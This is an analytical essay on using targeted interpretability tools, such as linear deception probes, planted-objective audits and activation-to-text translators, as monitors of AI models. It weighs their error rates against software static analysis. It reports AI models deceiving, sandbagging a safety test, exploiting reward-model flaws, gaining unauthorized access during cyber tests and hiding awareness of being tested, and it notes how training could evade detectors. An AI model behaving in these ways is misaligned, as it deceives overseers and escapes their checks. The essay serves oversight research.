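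Anthropic's interpretability team later made a similar change. Its main goal used to be to fully understand how networks work, but it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved. Another is that a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

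Some interpretability researchers compare networks to software. Olah likens features and circuits to assembly instructions, which programmers rarely work with but can fall back on to check a claim about a program. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, whom testingthewaters quotes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), compare their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Both comparisons concern understanding the whole program. The comparison between targeted interpretability and static analyzers such as Astrée or Coverity is a further step that these researchers don't take in those passages, so their authority doesn't support it. It depends on four premises:

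1. Dangerous conduct falls under a few properties that people can name.
2. Each property leaves an internal sign that researchers can specify without explaining the rest of the network.
3. Researchers can measure how often a detector for that sign raises false alarms and how often it misses.
4. Enough narrow checks together lower the risk.

### Can people name the dangers?

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported another, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit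 of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults when it released earlier models.

A handful of serious incidents came down to two kinds of conduct that people had already named, which gives the first premise some support. But having names for them didn't prevent the incidents, and a detector for lies might not have helped, because a model can break into a computer without deceiving anyone about it. The names are also imprecise, so anyone building a detector for motivated reasoning would first have to decide how it differs from an honest mistake.

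Experience with software gives some reason to expect gaps in any list of properties to check. Most of the missed bugs that Habib and Pradel examined matched no pattern that bug-finding tools look for, and AI tools found errors in curl that no general-purpose rule covered. A language model is used in a far wider range of situations than curl. Developers can add a property to the list after each new kind of incident, as Facebook did with security bugs, but only if someone notices the incident.

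### Linear probes for deception

A linear probe is about the simplest detector there is for an internal sign. Researchers collect activations from one layer of a model on examples that they have labeled honest or deceptive. If h is the list of activations, the probe computes the score

s = w · h + b,

where w contains one weight for each activation and b is a constant. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, chooses w and b so that deceptive examples tend to score high and honest ones low. With only two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0, the activations (3, 1) would score 5 and (1, 3) would score −1. A monitor then flags every response whose score exceeds some threshold. None of this requires an explanation of the rest of the network.

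In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples and tested them in more realistic situations, such as ones where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, so a useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. The researchers still consider this performance insufficient for a robust defense.

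One weakness is that the 1 percent false-alarm rate comes from chat unrelated to deception. A deployed monitor would also process conversations where a user asks for help with a detective story or asks how a famous fraud worked, and the rate on those could be much higher.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that use tools, with less success:

| Test | AUROC | False alarms allowed | Deception caught |
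|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.96–0.999 | 1% of ordinary chat responses | 95–99% |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | 0.979 | 2% of neutral turns | 56.8% |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification | 0.979 | 1% of neutral turns | 18.9% |
| *AgentDecept*, also concealment and equivocation | 0.943 | 2% of neutral turns | 35.9% |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.979 can miss four out of five deceptive responses because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while a monitor has to use a strict one. Suppose that 2 percent of honest responses score higher than four fifths of the deceptive ones but lower than the top fifth, and that all other honest responses score lower than every deceptive one. The AUROC is then 0.984, but a threshold strict enough to flag only 1 percent of honest responses catches only the top fifth of the deceptive ones.

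The set-up in *AgentDecept* also differed in using two models. The agent was Google's Gemini, and the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed a record of Gemini's actions. The probe therefore had no access to Gemini's internal state. It may have detected what falsification looks like to a reader, which would be useful but is different from detecting it inside the model that falsified something. A probe on Gemini's own activations might do better or worse.

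### What the probe has found

A probe can succeed without anyone knowing what it responds to. In an example Olah gives from image recognition, a network has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer just before it combines them into a dog head detector. A probe trained on the earlier layer will find a "dog head detector" there, because those parts together predict a dog head very well, even though the network has no such feature yet. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says more generally that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. A probe trained to detect lying may partly detect formality if the liars in its training examples also tend to write more formally.

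*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) also found multiple directions associated with deception. The researchers had models argue for plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, and trained probes to tell these arguments from honest ones. To look for further directions, they removed the directions a probe relied on from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Some may be harmless duplicates, and others may only correlate with deception. But a monitor that tracks only one direction could miss a lie that shows up mainly on another.

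Boxo and colleagues' probes also worked better on larger models. They did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and passed 90 percent on versions trained to reason. So larger models have an internal sign of deception, at least in the situations researchers have tried, and researchers can find it without explaining the rest of the network. But they specify deception with a set of labeled examples, so they have to test whether the sign carries over to each different kind of deception.

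### Error rates in use

Deception is presumably rare in ordinary use, so even a monitor that flags few honest responses can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads a million responses, 1,000 of them deceptive, and flags 95 percent of the deceptive responses and 1 percent of the honest ones. It raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms are real. The Coverity developers aimed for fewer than 20 percent of alarms to be false. To meet that target while still catching 95 percent of the deceptive responses, the monitor could flag only about one in 4,200 honest responses.

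False alarms are a bigger problem in long tasks. If an agent takes 20 turns to finish a harmless task, and each turn has an independent 2 percent chance of setting off the probe, about a third of such tasks will produce at least one false alarm.

A probe takes little compute, so developers can use it to pick out responses for a slower check by another language model before people review them. If the slower check dismissed 95 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the true ones, about 500 false alarms and 855 true ones would remain, so most of the alarms people reviewed would be true. However, the two stages together would miss 14.5 percent of the deceptive responses, up from 5 percent with the probe alone.

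### Auditing a model with a planted objective

A miss rate is harder to measure than a false-alarm rate because researchers need confirmed examples of dangerous behavior. One solution is to build a model with a known fault and see whether auditors can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this by training a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of these flaws. The model also exploited the others, which it had encountered only in the documents. This suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a collection of habits.

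Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw out odd behavior. The fourth team failed. It was the only one without access to the model's internals, but it also lacked the training data, so the result doesn't show how much access to the internals helped.

Four teams is also a very small sample. If we treat their results as independent trials, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. All four teams examined the same faulty model and no ordinary one, so the experiment can't show how often auditors would mistakenly report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

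Anthropic later tested its pre-deployment audits on models it had trained to sabotage the company. The title of its January 2026 post, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, states both the success and the main limitation, since an overt saboteur is the easy case. Tests with planted objectives probably overstate how well auditors perform, for the same reason that tests with planted bugs overstate how well a bug-finder performs. The people who plant an objective choose one they can describe, and their method of planting it leaves traces in the training data. The miss rate for planted faults is still useful, but the rate for faults that arise on their own is likely to be higher.

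### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that, unlike a probe, needs neither a named property nor labeled examples. It consists of two copies of the language model under study, one trained to turn an activation into a short text and the other to turn the text back into the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. Only the text passes between the copies, so it has to carry information about what the activation contains.

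During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used these texts to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked such findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Access to training data had made the result of the 2025 experiment harder to interpret.

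Lindsey also wants interpretability to catch misaligned behavior as it happens, in training and in deployment. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models' written reasoning may become less reliable. A tool that translates activations into text could serve as such a monitor.

The main doubt is whether the texts are true. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward a faithful explanation, so a text could convey the gist of an activation and add a detail that the activation doesn't contain, as long as the detail does little harm to the reconstruction. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the translator can hallucinate the thoughts that people are trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which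 part of the text. Free text is also harder to score than a probe, which has an error rate on a fixed set of examples, because somebody first has to decide what counts as an error in each sentence.

Other tools produce output that is easier to check than full sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that lists concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It estimates how activations at each layer affect what comes later, averaged over many examples. An improved version sorts the activations into clusters, mostly ignores clusters that produce poor results, and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Like the text translator, the tool can find something nobody was looking for, so it partly compensates for gaps in the list of named dangers.

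### Do more checks add up?

Two detectors that each miss 20 percent of deceptive responses will together miss 4 percent if their mistakes are independent. If they miss the same responses, the second adds nothing. Two probes trained on the same examples and the same layer are likely to share many of their mistakes, much as two network verifiers shared a bug because both used the same library. Checks that work in different ways, such as a probe, a review of the model's written reasoning, and limits on what an agent can access, are less likely to fail in the same cases.

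Adding detectors increases false alarms more reliably than it increases real catches. Thirty independent detectors that each flag 1 percent of ordinary responses would together flag 26 percent of them. A new check is therefore worth adding only if what it catches justifies the attention it takes away from the other checks.

Nanda doesn't expect interpretability to cover everything. In Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview, picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people muddle through, provided they combine interpretability with other techniques. Coverity reasoned similarly, accepting that it would miss some bugs in return for finding many others. This argument supports the claim that narrow checks lower the risk, but it doesn't show how much risk remains. The coverage Nanda hopes for is also an average, and the missed concepts might be the ones that matter.

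### Where networks differ from code

Deception has no exact definition, unlike division by zero. An actor playing a liar, a model that repeats a false statement from its training data and a model that leaves out an awkward fact are borderline cases for different reasons. Olah concedes that it is very unclear how to capture what makes a failure "deliberate". Researchers can choose narrower targets, as *AgentDecept* does when it separates falsification from concealment and equivocation. "The agent reported a test result that its own log contradicts" is nearly as precise as a rule about locks. But each narrower target leaves out some of what people mean by deception, so finding no examples of any of them wouldn't show that the model doesn't deceive.

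A more technical objection is that nothing defines what a network's activations represent. The network's arithmetic is as well defined as that of any C program, which is why verifiers can prove facts about it. But the C standard defines what an array index is, and a programmer chose which variable would hold it, whereas nobody decided which direction in a network would mean "this statement is false". Superposition also makes probes harder to interpret, because an unrelated feature can affect a probe's reading. If the feature's direction has an overlap of 0.3 with the probe's, a feature of strength 10 adds 3 to the reading.

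Experiments can help establish what a feature means. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, researchers changed the strength of a feature and checked whether the model's output changed as their label predicted. It did for the safety-relevant features they describe, which is better evidence than a correlation. Coverity's researchers also worked without a full definition when they used statistics to infer which Linux functions belonged in pairs. Their method found real bugs but could not prove that none remained, and probes have the same limitation.

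The hardest objection to answer is that training may produce behavior in a language model that a detector misses, whereas programmers don't write bugs to get past Coverity. This could happen if training favors versions of the model that the detector doesn't flag. Developers could cause this unintentionally by retraining a model until the detector stops flagging it. The closest case in software is the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, where attackers look for programs that the verifier wrongly accepts. Developers can keep detectors out of training and reserve some for a final check, but they still have to measure miss rates again after each round of training, because a rate measured on an earlier version of the model may no longer apply.

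### The case for a fuller explanation

Researchers still have reasons to try to explain whole networks, even though probes have succeeded. Olah argues that someone who searches a network for support for a plausible guess will usually find it, because so much of the network's activity correlates with the guess. The dog head detector is a harmless example. With deception, the same mistake could lead people to trust a monitor that tracks something other than deception. Building up from small, well-understood circuits gives researchers something to check such guesses against.

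Explaining more of a model might also help with dangers that nobody has named. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, observes that jailbreaks, tricks that get around a model's safeguards, can only be found by trial. If people could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. People relying on narrow detectors could only keep adding more of them.

Some critics also doubt that measurable goals lead to important discoveries. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has to compete with simpler methods that don't examine the model's internals, so work survives if it beats them on a benchmark, whether or not it produces understanding. Both are fair warnings about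 how a field spends its time, but neither shows that full explanation is achievable, and Anthropic's team changed course after years of trying to achieve it.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) challenges the pessimists most directly. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. They had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model that shaped the field's views. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata now thinks people can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

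If that is right, listing what the parts of a network do is far more feasible than it seemed in 2023. Testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the result holds for their unpublished architectures. According to the same post, Goodfire found that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one kind of language model raises its average error by only 2.9 percent. The compression is impressive, but average error is a poor measure of rare behavior, which could depend on activations that rarely matter otherwise.

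Knowing what each neuron responds to isn't enough to know what the network will do, just as a list of a program's variables isn't enough to tell whether it can divide by zero. Someone would still have to choose a particular property and trace it through the connections. A fuller explanation would help most at that stage, because it could replace a probe's correlation with a known mechanism that a proof could then use. Gross and colleagues used mechanisms this way in proofs about small transformers they had trained to find the largest of four numbers.
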